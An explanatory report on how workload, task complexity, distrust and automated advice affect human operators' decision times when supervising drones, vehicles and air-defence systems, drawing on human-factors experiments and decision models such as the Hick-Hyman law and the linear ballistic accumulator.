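# Workload, distrust and decision time in the supervision of autonomous systems

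## The operator's role and the parts of a decision time

Drones now fly search patterns, automated vehicles steer through traffic, and air-defence batteries pick out incoming missiles and aim at them. In most such systems a person, the operator, still supervises the machine. The operator can approve, change or stop what it does, but may have only seconds to do so. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, examine how long these decisions take, how good they are and what slows them down.

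In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors a machine that carries out the task itself. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter from about 2005, describe this as a loop with a computer in the middle. Sensors feed the computer, the computer drives the actuators that do the physical work, and the operator reads displays and sends commands from time to time. Unlike a driver steering by hand, who is usually watching the road when something happens, a supervisor may be busy elsewhere and has to turn back to the machine before any decision can start.

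*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, warns that users of automated systems may have a higher mental workload than people who control a process manually, because monitoring, diagnosis and planning all take effort.

In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine depend on each other to reach a shared goal. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) requires that both pursue the same goal, affect the current state of the problem, and coordinate their actions. A machine that needs direct instruction and only completes assigned functions is a tool. The paper gives the example of a team in a collapsed building, where a drone finds survivors and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them from the rubble and brings them to a human medic. The medic does not direct the robot minute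 by minute, but must decide whom to treat first each time it arrives, so the robot's arrivals set the medic's pace.

### Approving and vetoing

The effect of a slow decision depends on what the machine does in the meantime. The FAA prints a well-known ranking of ten levels of automation, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human intervention. At one level near the middle, the system executes an action once the operator approves it. At the next level up, the system acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

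An operator who is late, distracted or undecided prevents the action under an approval rule but lets it happen under a veto rule. Which is worse depends on the case. People can die from a missing approval if a missile is heading for a crowded base, or from a missing veto if the radar track is a friendly aircraft.

The Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch ("management by consent"). In the automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision ("management by exception"). According to Cummings and colleagues, crews typically left the system in automatic mode. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues trace Patriot's friendly-fire record at least partly to a poor understanding of human limits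 in supervisory control. Patriot batteries close to one another could produce false targets on the screen, and 15 seconds was not enough time to sort these out and establish through another channel whether a track was friend or foe. After the investigations, the US Army admitted to other problems: it had no standard for Patriot training, and its procedures for the automatic mode were unclear.

The FAA advises that automation should at most suggest a preferred action when uncertainty and risk are greater. That would rule out a system that fires a missile unless the operator vetoes it, but the FAA was writing for civil systems, where a delay of a few seconds rarely has consequences as severe as the loss of a base.

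US military policy classifies these weapons mainly by who selects the target. In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon system is one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous system selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. These classes only loosely match the distinction between approving and vetoing. A homing missile, for example, can count as semi-autonomous although nobody approves anything after the launch. The Department of Defense also requires interfaces that clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This affects timing because an operator who thinks that the machine needs approval, when it will act unless vetoed, will wrongly believe that it is safe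 to delay.

People routinely conflate the terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The popular phrase "human in the loop" could describe either arrangement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) before the 2023 revision, says the phrase had never appeared in the department's policy. The official wording may soon change again. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), but no new text appears to have come out by early December.

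### Task load and workload, trust and reliance

Task load is the demand a situation places on the operator, measured by the number of vehicles, options, messages and events per minute. An experimenter can count it and set it in advance. Workload is the share of the operator's mental capacity that the task load takes up, and it varies from person to person. Cummings and colleagues similarly distinguish actual complexity, which objective criteria can describe, from perceived complexity, which depends on the observer. They also note that some operators may have a much higher threshold for handling workload than others. A good display reduces the workload from a given number of vehicles by letting the operator see what they would otherwise have to work out in their head.

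Supervising six drones may be easy for one operator and impossible for another, so researchers can't measure workload by counting drones. They infer it, for example, from questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, from eye movements or from heart rate. The FAA advises designers to avoid both very high and very low workload, since automation can take work away from someone who already has too little to do.

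Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude, roughly, that the machine will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose, whereas reliance is behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to switch it on but run out of time. An operator who doubts a recommendation may also approve it because the deadline leaves no way of checking it. A log of approvals is therefore weak evidence of trust.

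Distrust is the expectation that the machine may fail or mislead, and it leads people to check, override or stop using the machine. It may be well founded. Lee and See use the word more narrowly, to mean trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities. They call the opposite error overtrust, and they call trust that matches those capabilities calibrated. On that view, an operator who doubts a bad sensor is well calibrated and is right to take the time to check it.

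It also helps to distinguish compliance, which is acting when the machine advises or alerts, from reliance, which in the strict sense is leaving the machine alone when it does not. The main risk of false alarms is lower compliance. The FAA warns that users tend to ignore, mistrust or turn off an alarm that is seldom true. The same users may still take its silence as proof that all is well. Records from veto arrangements are especially hard to interpret, because an operator who did not press the button may have checked and agreed, trusted the machine without looking, or been busy with another screen.

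### The steps between signal and choice

Decision time runs from when information or a recommendation appears until the operator commits to a choice. Reaction time is the time from a signal to the first response. If an operator silences an alarm after one second and takes another fourteen to decide what to do about it, the reaction time is one second and the decision time is fifteen.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split most tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can take over any of these stages to some degree. In those fifteen seconds, a supervisor goes through much the same stages, with one addition.

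The operator first has to notice that something has changed. Competing tasks delay this step the most, because a signal on one screen can go unnoticed while the operator is working at another. The operator then has to understand what the signals mean and what is likely to happen next. This takes longer when there are more objects, and more relations between them, to sort out. It can also take longer after an interruption, if the operator has to work out again what was clear a minute ago.

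Automation adds a checking step to the operator's decision. When a machine has analysed the situation and proposed an answer, the operator no longer has to produce one but may have to check it against raw sensor data or a radio call. This illustrates Parasuraman and colleagues' point that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Distrust mainly affects this checking step. An operator who trusts the machine completely may skip it, which saves time only as long as the machine is right.

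After checking, the operator chooses, which takes longer when there are more options or when they are hard to tell apart. The operator then acts by entering the choice at the controls, and is committed to it from that moment. The display affects every step. Its design can make it easier or harder to spot a signal, understand the situation, find the machine's reasons, and locate the approve button.

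Real operators do not go through these steps in order. Someone who is checking one alert may notice another and start again. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a later exchange about models of this kind, agree with Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The steps are best treated as a way to divide up the decision time. A computer log usually records only when the recommendation appeared and when the operator pressed a key. The time spent checking must be inferred, unless something else, such as an eye tracker or a record of opened windows, gives evidence of it.

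### A time budget

As an invented example, suppose there are 30 seconds to act after an event. Sensing and communication take 8 seconds, which leaves the operator 22, and the operator usually needs 15 to decide. The table shows this timeline and a second one in which the decision takes 30% longer, the delay attributed to distrust in one claim about air defence. The second timeline assigns all the extra time to checking.

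| Step | Usual decision (seconds on the clock) | 30% longer (seconds on the clock) | What lengthens the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and communication | 0–8 | 0–8 | Slow sensors or links |
| Noticing | 8–10 | 8–10 | Competing tasks, cluttered display |
| Understanding | 10–14 | 10–14 | Complexity, interruptions, poor display |
| Checking | 14–19 | 14–23.5 | Distrust, reasons or raw data hard to find |
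| Choosing | 19–22 | 23.5–26.5 | Complexity, many similar options |
| Acting | 22–23 | 26.5–27.5 | Awkward controls |
| Margin left | 7 | 2.5 | |

The decision time grows by 4.5 seconds, from 15 to 19.5, and the margin falls from 7 seconds to 2.5. A 30% delay therefore removes 64% of the margin. In general, if T is the time the event leaves, S the time for sensing and communication, and D the usual decision time, the margin is T − S − D, and a 30% delay reduces it by 0.3 × D. How much this matters depends on the original margin. If the event had left 60 seconds, the margin would have fallen from 37 seconds to 32.5, and the delay would hardly have mattered. If the operator had usually needed 17 seconds, the delayed decision would have taken 22.1 seconds and come too late.

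The delay almost doubles the checking time, from 5 seconds to 9.5, but makes the whole decision only 30% longer. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which interval it refers to. An operator with several machines may also have several of these intervals running at once, which limits fan-out, the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively.

### Why a mean time is not enough

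Most experiments on decision time report a mean, which can hide missed deadlines. In an invented example with the same 22-second deadline, an operator makes ten decisions with each of two displays. With display A, every decision takes 15 seconds. With display B, eight take 11 seconds and two take 31. The mean is 15 seconds for both displays, but the operator misses the deadline twice with display B and never with display A. If the computer stops recording at 22 seconds and the analyst leaves out the two unfinished decisions, display B's mean drops to 11 seconds and it appears to be the faster display.

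Such lopsided times are quite likely in supervisory work. According to the FAA, a user monitoring only a critical function can respond to a malfunction within one second, while a user attending to another task will need several. If the data include both situations, the average may describe neither. When decisions have a deadline, a designer needs to know the spread of the times and, above all, the share of decisions that come too late.

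Decision times need to be read alongside accuracy. An operator who approves every recommendation without reading it will decide quickly, but will also approve every mistake the machine makes. A slower mean may come from confusion or from an operator who has begun to catch errors, and the times alone don't show which. A display that saves three seconds has helped only if the operator still rejects wrong recommendations. Wojton and colleagues therefore list timeliness, error rates and decision quality as separate measures of human performance.

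## How task complexity and competing tasks lengthen decisions

An operator may need two seconds to approve one clear recommendation but a minute to choose among several plans with different strengths and weaknesses. Complexity mostly adds time to understanding and choosing, while competing tasks can delay any step of the decision.

### What makes a decision complex

Suppose a drone has to make an emergency landing and its operator must pick the site. Choosing among eight sites takes longer than choosing between two, and choosing between two similar fields takes longer than choosing between a field and a car park. The decision also takes longer when the operator has more attributes to weigh. If these are distance, wind, slope and the people nearby, four sites mean sixteen facts to look up, and the closest site may be the most crowded. Uncertainty adds further delay if the wind report is old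 and the operator looks for a newer one.

A choice between only two options can still be hard. In *Spatio-Temporal Segmentation of Eye Movements During Complex Decision Making*, Guérin-Dugué, Salomone and Campagne (2026) asked 56 participants, with an average age of 22, whether a drone should turn left or right to avoid traffic. The screen held 18 obstacles, but only one, two or three of them stood on or near the path to avoid, and participants had 6.6 seconds to find these and answer. Guérin-Dugué and colleagues cite earlier findings that weak evidence lengthens decisions and makes people look back and forth more between sources of information.

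Workload can depend as much on how objects are arranged as on how many there are. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (December 2025) describes an air-traffic control simulation in which heavier traffic and more complex airspace both raised workload ratings, but the ratings did not differ significantly between medium and high complexity. This may be because the medium scenario put the same number of flights on fewer routes, so the aircraft were closer together.

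### The Hick-Hyman law

The best-known formula for the effect of extra options takes its name from two psychologists, William Hick and Ray Hyman, who published their experiments in 1952 and 1953. For n equally likely options, it gives the reaction time as

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here a is the time needed to see the signal and move the hand, and b is the time that each doubling of the number of options adds. (Hick used n + 1 to allow for the possibility that no signal comes.) With invented but realistic values of 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds for b, a person needs 0.35 seconds with two options, 0.5 with four and 0.65 with eight.

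When some signals are more likely than others, the average information per signal, H, replaces log₂(n). It is calculated as H = Σ p × log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each signal. If one of two alerts accounts for 90% of alerts, H is 0.47 instead of 1, and the average reaction time drops to 0.27 seconds. Responses to the rare alert are slower than this average, and that alert may well be the one that matters most.

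The law describes quick responses to simple signals, and even there it has limits. Extra options add very little time when the response is obvious, such as pressing with whichever finger feels a vibration. After tens of thousands of practice trials, people can respond almost as quickly with four options as with two. With a long unsorted menu, decision time grows faster than the law predicts, because someone who has to read each item needs roughly twice as long for twice as many items.

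The law does not cover choices that require reasoning. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), people making decisions with a conversational agent took 53.6 seconds on average in a simple task and 76.2 seconds in a complex one. They remembered the scenarios about equally well, so inattention probably does not explain the difference. Under the law, with the values above, the number of options would have to double about 150 times to add 23 seconds. People making decisions that require reasoning spend most of their time working out what the options mean.

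### Decisions as a race

A different kind of model deals with the quality of the evidence and the caution of the person deciding. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, introduced the linear ballistic accumulator, which treats a choice as a race between the options. It works as follows:

1. Each option has its own accumulator, a running total of the evidence for it. The total begins at a starting point, which can be higher for an option that the person already expects to choose.
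2. Once the person has taken in the signal, each total grows at its own steady rate. Clear evidence for an option gives it a high rate.
3. The first total to reach the threshold decides the response. The other totals no longer matter.
4. Taking in the signal and making the movement need some extra time, called non-decision time.

For the winning option, the whole response therefore takes

time = (threshold − starting point) / rate + non-decision time

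Brown and Heathcote call only the first part "decision time", but a log that runs from the recommendation to the key press records the total time.

In an invented example, an operator has to approve or reject an incorrect recommendation. "Reject" starts at 10 and normally grows by 40 units per second. "Approve" starts at 30, because earlier recommendations were good, and grows by 20. The threshold is normally 90 and the non-decision time 0.5 seconds.

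| Situation | Threshold | Rate for "reject" | "Reject" would take (seconds) | "Approve" would take (seconds) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90 | 40 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Correct |
| Harder task | 90 | 32 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Correct |
| Much harder task | 90 | 25 | 3.7 | 3.5 | Wrong |
| More cautious operator | 130 | 40 | 3.5 | 5.5 | Correct |
| Hurried operator | 40 | 40 | 1.25 | 1.0 | Wrong |

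In the harder task, the correct total must rise by the same amount at a lower rate, so the decision takes (90 − 10) / 32 + 0.5 = 3.0 seconds. The cautious operator has better evidence but needs more of it, and takes (130 − 10) / 40 + 0.5 = 3.5 seconds. Both decisions are slower than usual, but the harder task brings the operator closer to an error, whereas caution widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. The hurried operator errs because a low threshold gives too much weight to the head start. Decision times and error rates together can therefore help distinguish difficulty from caution.

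In the model, starting points and rates vary at random between decisions, so the same operator can be fast, slow or wrong with the same screen. The model also produces skewed decision times, which make means misleading, because equal drops in the rate add more time when the rate is already low. With 80 units to cover, a drop from 40 to 30 units per second adds 0.67 seconds, and a drop from 30 to 20 adds 1.33 seconds.

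The race can include any number of options. Adding more tends, by itself, to make the first total reach the threshold sooner. But it also means more wrong options could win, so an operator who wants to stay as accurate as before has to raise the threshold and take longer.

Brown and Heathcote showed that the model fitted data from five published experiments, and other researchers have since applied it widely, including to decisions made with a machine's advice. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025) states that harder tasks and divided attention typically lower the rate, while caution raises the threshold. Time pressure can change both, so the two effects cannot always be separated.

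They also warn that the standard models assume one uninterrupted decision, with evidence of constant strength and a fixed threshold. An operator who glances at a recommendation and presses a key may come close to meeting these assumptions, but they don't hold when an operator opens a second window to check a radar track, answers the radio and then sees the track change course. For decisions like this, the race is useful mainly as a way of thinking, and rates estimated from decision times could mislead.

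### Two tasks at once

Operators usually have more than one decision to make. People can usually take in a second signal while still dealing with the first, but they have great difficulty choosing two responses at the same time. Psychologists call this the dual-task bottleneck, and Harold Pashler reviewed much of the evidence for it in 1994.

Suppose two alerts appear 0.2 seconds apart, and each takes 1.3 seconds to handle: 0.3 to take in, 0.8 to choose a response and 0.2 to press a key. The operator has taken in the second alert 0.5 seconds after the first appeared, but is still choosing a response to the first until 1.1 seconds. The second alert therefore waits 0.6 seconds, and its response comes 1.9 seconds after it appeared. If it had appeared at least 0.8 seconds after the first, it would not have had to wait.

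Researchers disagree about whether the bottleneck is a fixed limit or partly a strategy for keeping tasks apart. Practice can greatly reduce it in simple laboratory tasks, but supervisory decisions are seldom as uniform as those tasks, and they last much longer. An alert that arrives just after an operator begins a 15-second decision may wait for most of those 15 seconds, unless the operator interrupts that decision.

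Tasks also interfere when they need the same senses, memory or hands. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory predicts that an operator watching a video feed will cope better with a spoken message than a written one, although both still require thought. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual reality test of a task of this kind with 16 people aged 21 to 29, recruited at King's College London. Participants moved rocks with a robotic arm, either by steering it with a joystick or by looking at a rock and pressing a button to make the arm fetch it. With the second method, they chose where to put the rock in the same way.

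In some trials, participants also had to respond to sounds that came every 8 to 15 seconds. For a routine connection test, they could press either of two buttons. For an emergency alert, they had to tell whether it signaled high temperature or low oxygen and press the matching button.

Participants took an average of 47.65 seconds per rock with the joystick and 18.43 seconds under supervisory control. The sound alerts slowed joystick work proportionally more than supervisory work, by a factor of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). For example, if the alerts had added 5% to the supervisory times, they would have added about 13% to the joystick times. The alerts left participants' eyes free, but joystick users had to answer them on the controller they were using to steer the arm.

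These times cover the whole task, of which decisions were only a part, and the two conditions differed in both the input method and the amount of automation. The faster method, supervisory control, was also less accurate when the rocks had to go into a small target area. Participants placed 87.5% of them correctly, compared with 93.8% with the joystick.

Touch is another way to relieve the eyes. In *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 participants supervised a simulated drone and reported changes in the wind. They took 3.23 seconds on average with an information panel, 2.61 with extra visual cues and 1.67 with cues felt on the upper body. This fits the idea that their eyes were already busy, but the touch cues may just have been harder to miss.

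Conversation and memory tasks can interfere even if they leave the eyes and hands free. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 licensed drivers take over from an automated car in a simulator. Before the takeover, the drivers had nothing else to do, held a conversation, or did a memory test in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier. The kind of hazard affected the takeover more than these tasks did. A pedestrian in the road led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crashed vehicle did.

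Azimi and colleagues' results do not rule out that talking slows a driver's reactions. They timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first use of the pedals or steering wheel until the hazard was cleared, so they did not measure any hesitation before that first movement. Their simulator also recorded the controls only once a second, too coarsely to detect a delay of a few tenths of a second.

Switching between tasks takes time even when the tasks don't overlap. In simple laboratory tasks, people are often a few tenths of a second slower just after a switch, but returning to a complicated decision can take several seconds. For example, a 12-second decision interrupted by a 3-second radio call takes 17 seconds if the operator needs another 2 seconds to remember where they were.

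### Doubling the traffic beside a robot

Task load had uneven effects in an experiment by the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 32 participants aged 18 to 26, recruited through a university system open to students and local residents. The participants watched a simulated road while a robot searched a building. They had to identify people and vehicles on the road and answer the robot's questions about whether it had correctly understood who was there and what they were doing.

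A person or vehicle appeared about every 10 seconds at low task load and about every 5 seconds at high task load, and every participant worked at both levels. The robot told 17 participants whether it agreed with their answers, which gave them one more message to read, and did not reply to the other 15. The table shows mean response times.

| Response | No reply from robot: low → high load (seconds) | Reply from robot: low → high load (seconds) |
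|---|---|---|
| Answering the robot's questions | 3.6 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.0 |
| Identifying people | 3.5 → 3.9 | 4.3 → 4.9 |
| Identifying dangerous people | 4.2 → 4.0 | 4.0 → 6.0 |
| Identifying suspicious vehicles | 3.3 → 3.3 | 3.1 → 3.5 |
| Identifying stopped vehicles | 5.0 → 5.2 | 5.2 → 5.4 |

The one large increase was in decision time for dangerous people, which rose from 4 to 6 seconds in the group whose robot replied (p = 0.033). Wright and colleagues attribute this to the combination of demands. Participants could recognise a suspicious vehicle at a glance, but had to look at a person several times to see whether they carried a weapon or were approaching the building. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong almost 30% of the time even if task load had no effect.

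High load had a clearer effect on accuracy. Across all 32 participants, the share of dangerous people identified correctly fell from 90.4% to 81.3%. Most people and vehicles crossed the scene in about 10 seconds, so a participant who was too busy had little chance to respond late. The mean response time excludes missed targets, so it may understate how far participants fell behind.

The Hick-Hyman law also explains little of the time participants took to answer the robot's questions. The first answer was a choice between two buttons, which should take 0.35 seconds according to the worked values above. Participants took about ten times as long, presumably because they first had to notice the question and check what the person on the road was doing. Their wrong answers were faster than their right ones, at 3.2 seconds versus 3.8 under low load and 3.6 versus 3.9 under high load. Wright and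 colleagues suggest that participants who felt rushed answered too soon, which corresponds to a low threshold in the accumulator model. A strong expectation that the robot was right or wrong could also have caused quick errors.

Doubling the traffic did not make the work feel harder overall, with mean NASA-TLX scores between 51.6 and 53.2 in all four conditions. Adding a second task may increase perceived workload more than adding more of the same task. In the experiment with real-time strategy games in *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction* (April 2026), the mean score rose from 22.5 to 36.5 when participants handled two tasks at once instead of one.

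### Overload and underload

Overload occurs when the work takes more time or mental capacity than the operator has. If each event needs 4 seconds of attention, one every 10 seconds fills 40% of the operator's time, and one every 5 seconds fills 80%. A question every 15 seconds that also takes 4 seconds raises the second total to 107%, so the operator falls behind even if every decision is easy. Switching between tasks takes additional time that these figures leave out.

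An overloaded operator can let work wait, skip some of it or decide on less evidence. Letting work wait lengthens decision times, and the delays grow when several machines need help at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators of automated vehicles neglected requests longest when they had four at the same time. Deciding on less evidence shortens decision times but leads to more mistakes.

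Researchers usually define overload in advance, by the number of tasks. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) describes a simulated supervision job in which participants had several tasks, including radio communication. They received one radio request in the underload condition, two a minute at normal load and three a minute in overload. The researchers chose these levels using modelling software, but an experienced operator might still find the "overload" condition manageable.

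Underload, or too little work, can also slow responses. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor whose machine almost never fails similarly has to watch for rare events.

Part of the delay arises because the operator's attention has drifted and they notice the signal late. They may also have lost track of what the machine was doing and have to work that out before choosing. Even after they notice the signal, they can be slow to decide. Boag and colleagues note that fatigue and inattention can reduce the rate at which people gather evidence.

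In a May 2026 experiment on supervising an autopilot, *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, participants watched altitude, speed, heading and flap position for changes that lasted 3 seconds, and judged whether each change went in the same direction as the one before. One lapse could cause two errors, because anyone who missed a change would also compare the next one with the wrong reference.

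Underload and overload can follow each other within minutes. After two quiet hours, an operator may get several alarms at once, and has to find out what has been happening before dealing with any of them.

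## How a machine's advice changes the operator's decision

A machine's advice saves an overloaded operator time only if checking it is quicker than finding the answer. In a hypothetical example, an operator needs 10 seconds to decide unaided and 1 second to read the machine's advice. The advice is wrong one time in ten, and the operator then needs 5 more seconds to settle the disagreement. If checking the advice takes 4 seconds, the average decision takes 1 + 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5 seconds. If the operator can check it only by working out the answer independently, the average is 1 + 10 + 0.5 = 11.5 seconds, which is longer than the 10 seconds needed without advice.

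Checking a machine's advice can take less work than deciding without it. For example, an operator can check that a suggested landing site is safe by looking at that one site. But to check whether two aircraft will come too close, the operator has to compare the same speeds and distances as without advice.

### An aid that was right nine times in ten

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues studied this aircraft judgement in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021). Their 24 participants, aged 18 to 37, were psychology students and volunteers from a university's research pool rather than air-traffic controllers. Each made 2,400 decisions over two days, half with an aid.

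In every trial, two aircraft at the same altitude flew towards a crossing point. Participants had 8 seconds to judge whether the aircraft would pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. In the aided trials, "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" appeared next to each aircraft, and one recommendation in ten was wrong. The table compares these trials with unaided ones, and its times are means for correct answers only.

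| Advice | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy unaided | Time with aid (seconds) | Time unaided (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 | 2.03 |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 | 2.02 |

Correct advice made participants more accurate but no faster. Wrong advice made them less accurate, and their correct answers took 23% longer. Because nine in ten recommendations were correct, overall accuracy was about 92% with the aid and 89% without it, while the average correct answer took roughly 2.11 seconds instead of 2.03. For most purposes, the gain in accuracy is worth the small delay. But the longest delays came when the machine was wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs to step in before a deadline.

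Participants who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (r = 0.79).

### Two ways for advice to enter the race

To find out how advice had these effects, Strickland and colleagues fitted Brown and Heathcote's race model, in which evidence for each answer builds up until one total reaches a threshold. Advice could make evidence build up faster for the recommended answer, which they call excitation, or more slowly for the opposite answer, which they call inhibition.

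The two predict different decision times. In the invented example below, both evidence totals start at 10, the threshold is 90 and the non-decision time is 0.5 seconds. Without advice, evidence grows by 50 units per second for the correct answer and by 30 for the wrong one. Advice adds or removes 15.

| Situation | Correct answer would take (seconds) | Wrong answer would take (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
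| No advice | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Inhibition, correct advice | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Inhibition, wrong advice | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Excitation, correct advice | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Excitation, wrong advice | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The correct answer wins in every row, but rates vary at random from one decision to the next, so a narrower gap between the rates for the correct and wrong answers means more errors. With inhibition, correct advice widens the gap without speeding up the correct answer, while wrong advice narrows the gap and delays the correct answer. With excitation, correct advice would speed up the correct answer, and wrong advice would cause errors without delaying correct answers.

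The participants' results follow the inhibition pattern, and the fitted model also supports it. The model's estimate of inhibition was about 10 to 13 standard deviations from zero, while its estimate of excitation was only 2 to 3. Thresholds barely changed, so the aid did not make people noticeably more or less cautious. Strickland and colleagues also tested whether advice gave the recommended answer a head start, and found no support for that.

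Inhibition has a safety advantage over excitation because it can't produce an answer without evidence from a source other than the advice. Excitation of 15 units per second would carry the recommended answer over the threshold after 5.8 seconds, even if the operator took in nothing from the screen.

### When advice becomes a trigger

Participants in the experiment had good reasons not to rely on the aid. In the aided trials, their bonus rose by one point for a correct answer, and fell by one for wrongly rejecting advice and by nine for wrongly accepting it. Someone who accepted all 600 recommendations in a block would have gained 540 points for the correct ones and lost 540 for the 60 wrong ones, and so earned no bonus. Participants did not know the exact weights, but they were warned in the instructions that accepting wrong advice would lower their bonus substantially more than rejecting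 correct advice. The aid was also only about as accurate as they were, so they had little to gain by deferring to it.

In the follow-up *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022, in print 2023) varied the aid's reliability in the same kind of task. An aid that was right 75% of the time affected answers and response times less than one that was right 95% of the time, and participants trusted it less. The 75% aid's advice mainly influenced how participants weighed the evidence on the screen, while the 95% aid's advice counted directly as evidence for an answer (excitation).

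According to Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. This implies that the same aid could work largely through inhibition for an expert but also through excitation for a novice. It also means that a more reliable aid is more likely to save time, but partly because its users need less evidence of their own before they answer.

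Trust seems to affect how people use advice. In the follow-up, the more participants said they trusted the aid, the more they tended to count its advice directly as evidence. The 2021 experiment had found no significant link between trust ratings and how much the aid helped or hurt performance, but with only 24 participants, it could have detected only a strong one.

### Tasks in which advice saves time

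The aircraft task showed participants everything they needed on the screen at once, and they decided in about two seconds, so the aid could save little time. The same problem arises with even simpler judgements. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 36 students each, asking them whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students worked alone or with a suggestion from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time.

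When each aid had its own session, students answered about as fast with the 82% aid as alone, and more slowly with the 50% aid. When the aided and unaided trials came in random order, students were fastest alone. In the first experiment, correct answers took longer when the better aid gave wrong advice than when it gave correct advice, by 77 milliseconds on hard shapes and 50 on easy ones.

Zhang and colleagues also looked beyond the means, using a measure called the capacity coefficient:

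C(t) = ln F(t, unaided) / ln F(t, aided)

F(t) is the share of answers given by time t. If people give half the unaided answers and 60% of the aided ones within 0.6 seconds, C is 0.69 / 0.51, or about 1.36. A value above 1 means that the aid made people more efficient. With correct advice, the students' overall scores did not differ detectably from the level expected with no gain or loss in efficiency. With wrong advice, they fell below that level for easy shapes in the first experiment and for all shapes in the second. The better aid still raised accuracy on hard shapes in the second experiment, but it did not save time.

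Results differ when people have to collect the evidence step by step. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), 126 participants tried to pick out a hostile ship in a changing scene. They took an average of 15.9 steps to decide with an aid, compared with 20.0 without one, and were also more accurate with the aid. Each step took time, so an aid that pointed to the right ship early could cut the search short. Strickland and colleagues likewise expect an aid to speed up decisions if it reliably directs the operator's eyes to the right place.

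The label on the advice can also affect decision time. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 46 of the 47 people they recruited online to check X-rays for broken bones. Each image came with advice labelled as coming from an AI or from other participants, and people pressed a key to agree or disagree. They took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, although they accepted advice about equally often under both labels. Responses to AI-labelled advice were also slower in a second experiment, which attributed the human advice to expert radiologists.

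In the fitted model, this delay came from a higher threshold, meaning more caution, and not from slower accumulation of evidence. That does not contradict the aircraft results, because van Maanen and colleagues compared two sources of advice, while Strickland and colleagues compared advice with none. Many supervisors approve or reject recommendations, which is closer to the X-ray task than to the aircraft task. A coding error in the first experiment made the "AI" advice correct in 64% of trials and the "human" advice correct in 67%, which could have made people slightly warier of the AI.

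### Information support and decision support

A designer can also choose how much the advice covers. Information support covers the first two of Parasuraman and colleagues' stages, acquiring and analysing information. It might show how far each available drone is from each target. Decision support also recommends which drone to send.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published in 2007. It used a targeting simulation to compare one aid that supplied information with three that supported the decision itself to different degrees. All four improved performance when their output was correct. When the output was wrong, people decided less accurately than with no aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific action as the best.

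Decision support is riskier than information support. One likely reason is that operators who receive only information still have to make the choice, and may notice in the process that something does not fit. An operator can approve a specific recommendation without working through the choice. Skipping that step also makes decision support more likely to save time.

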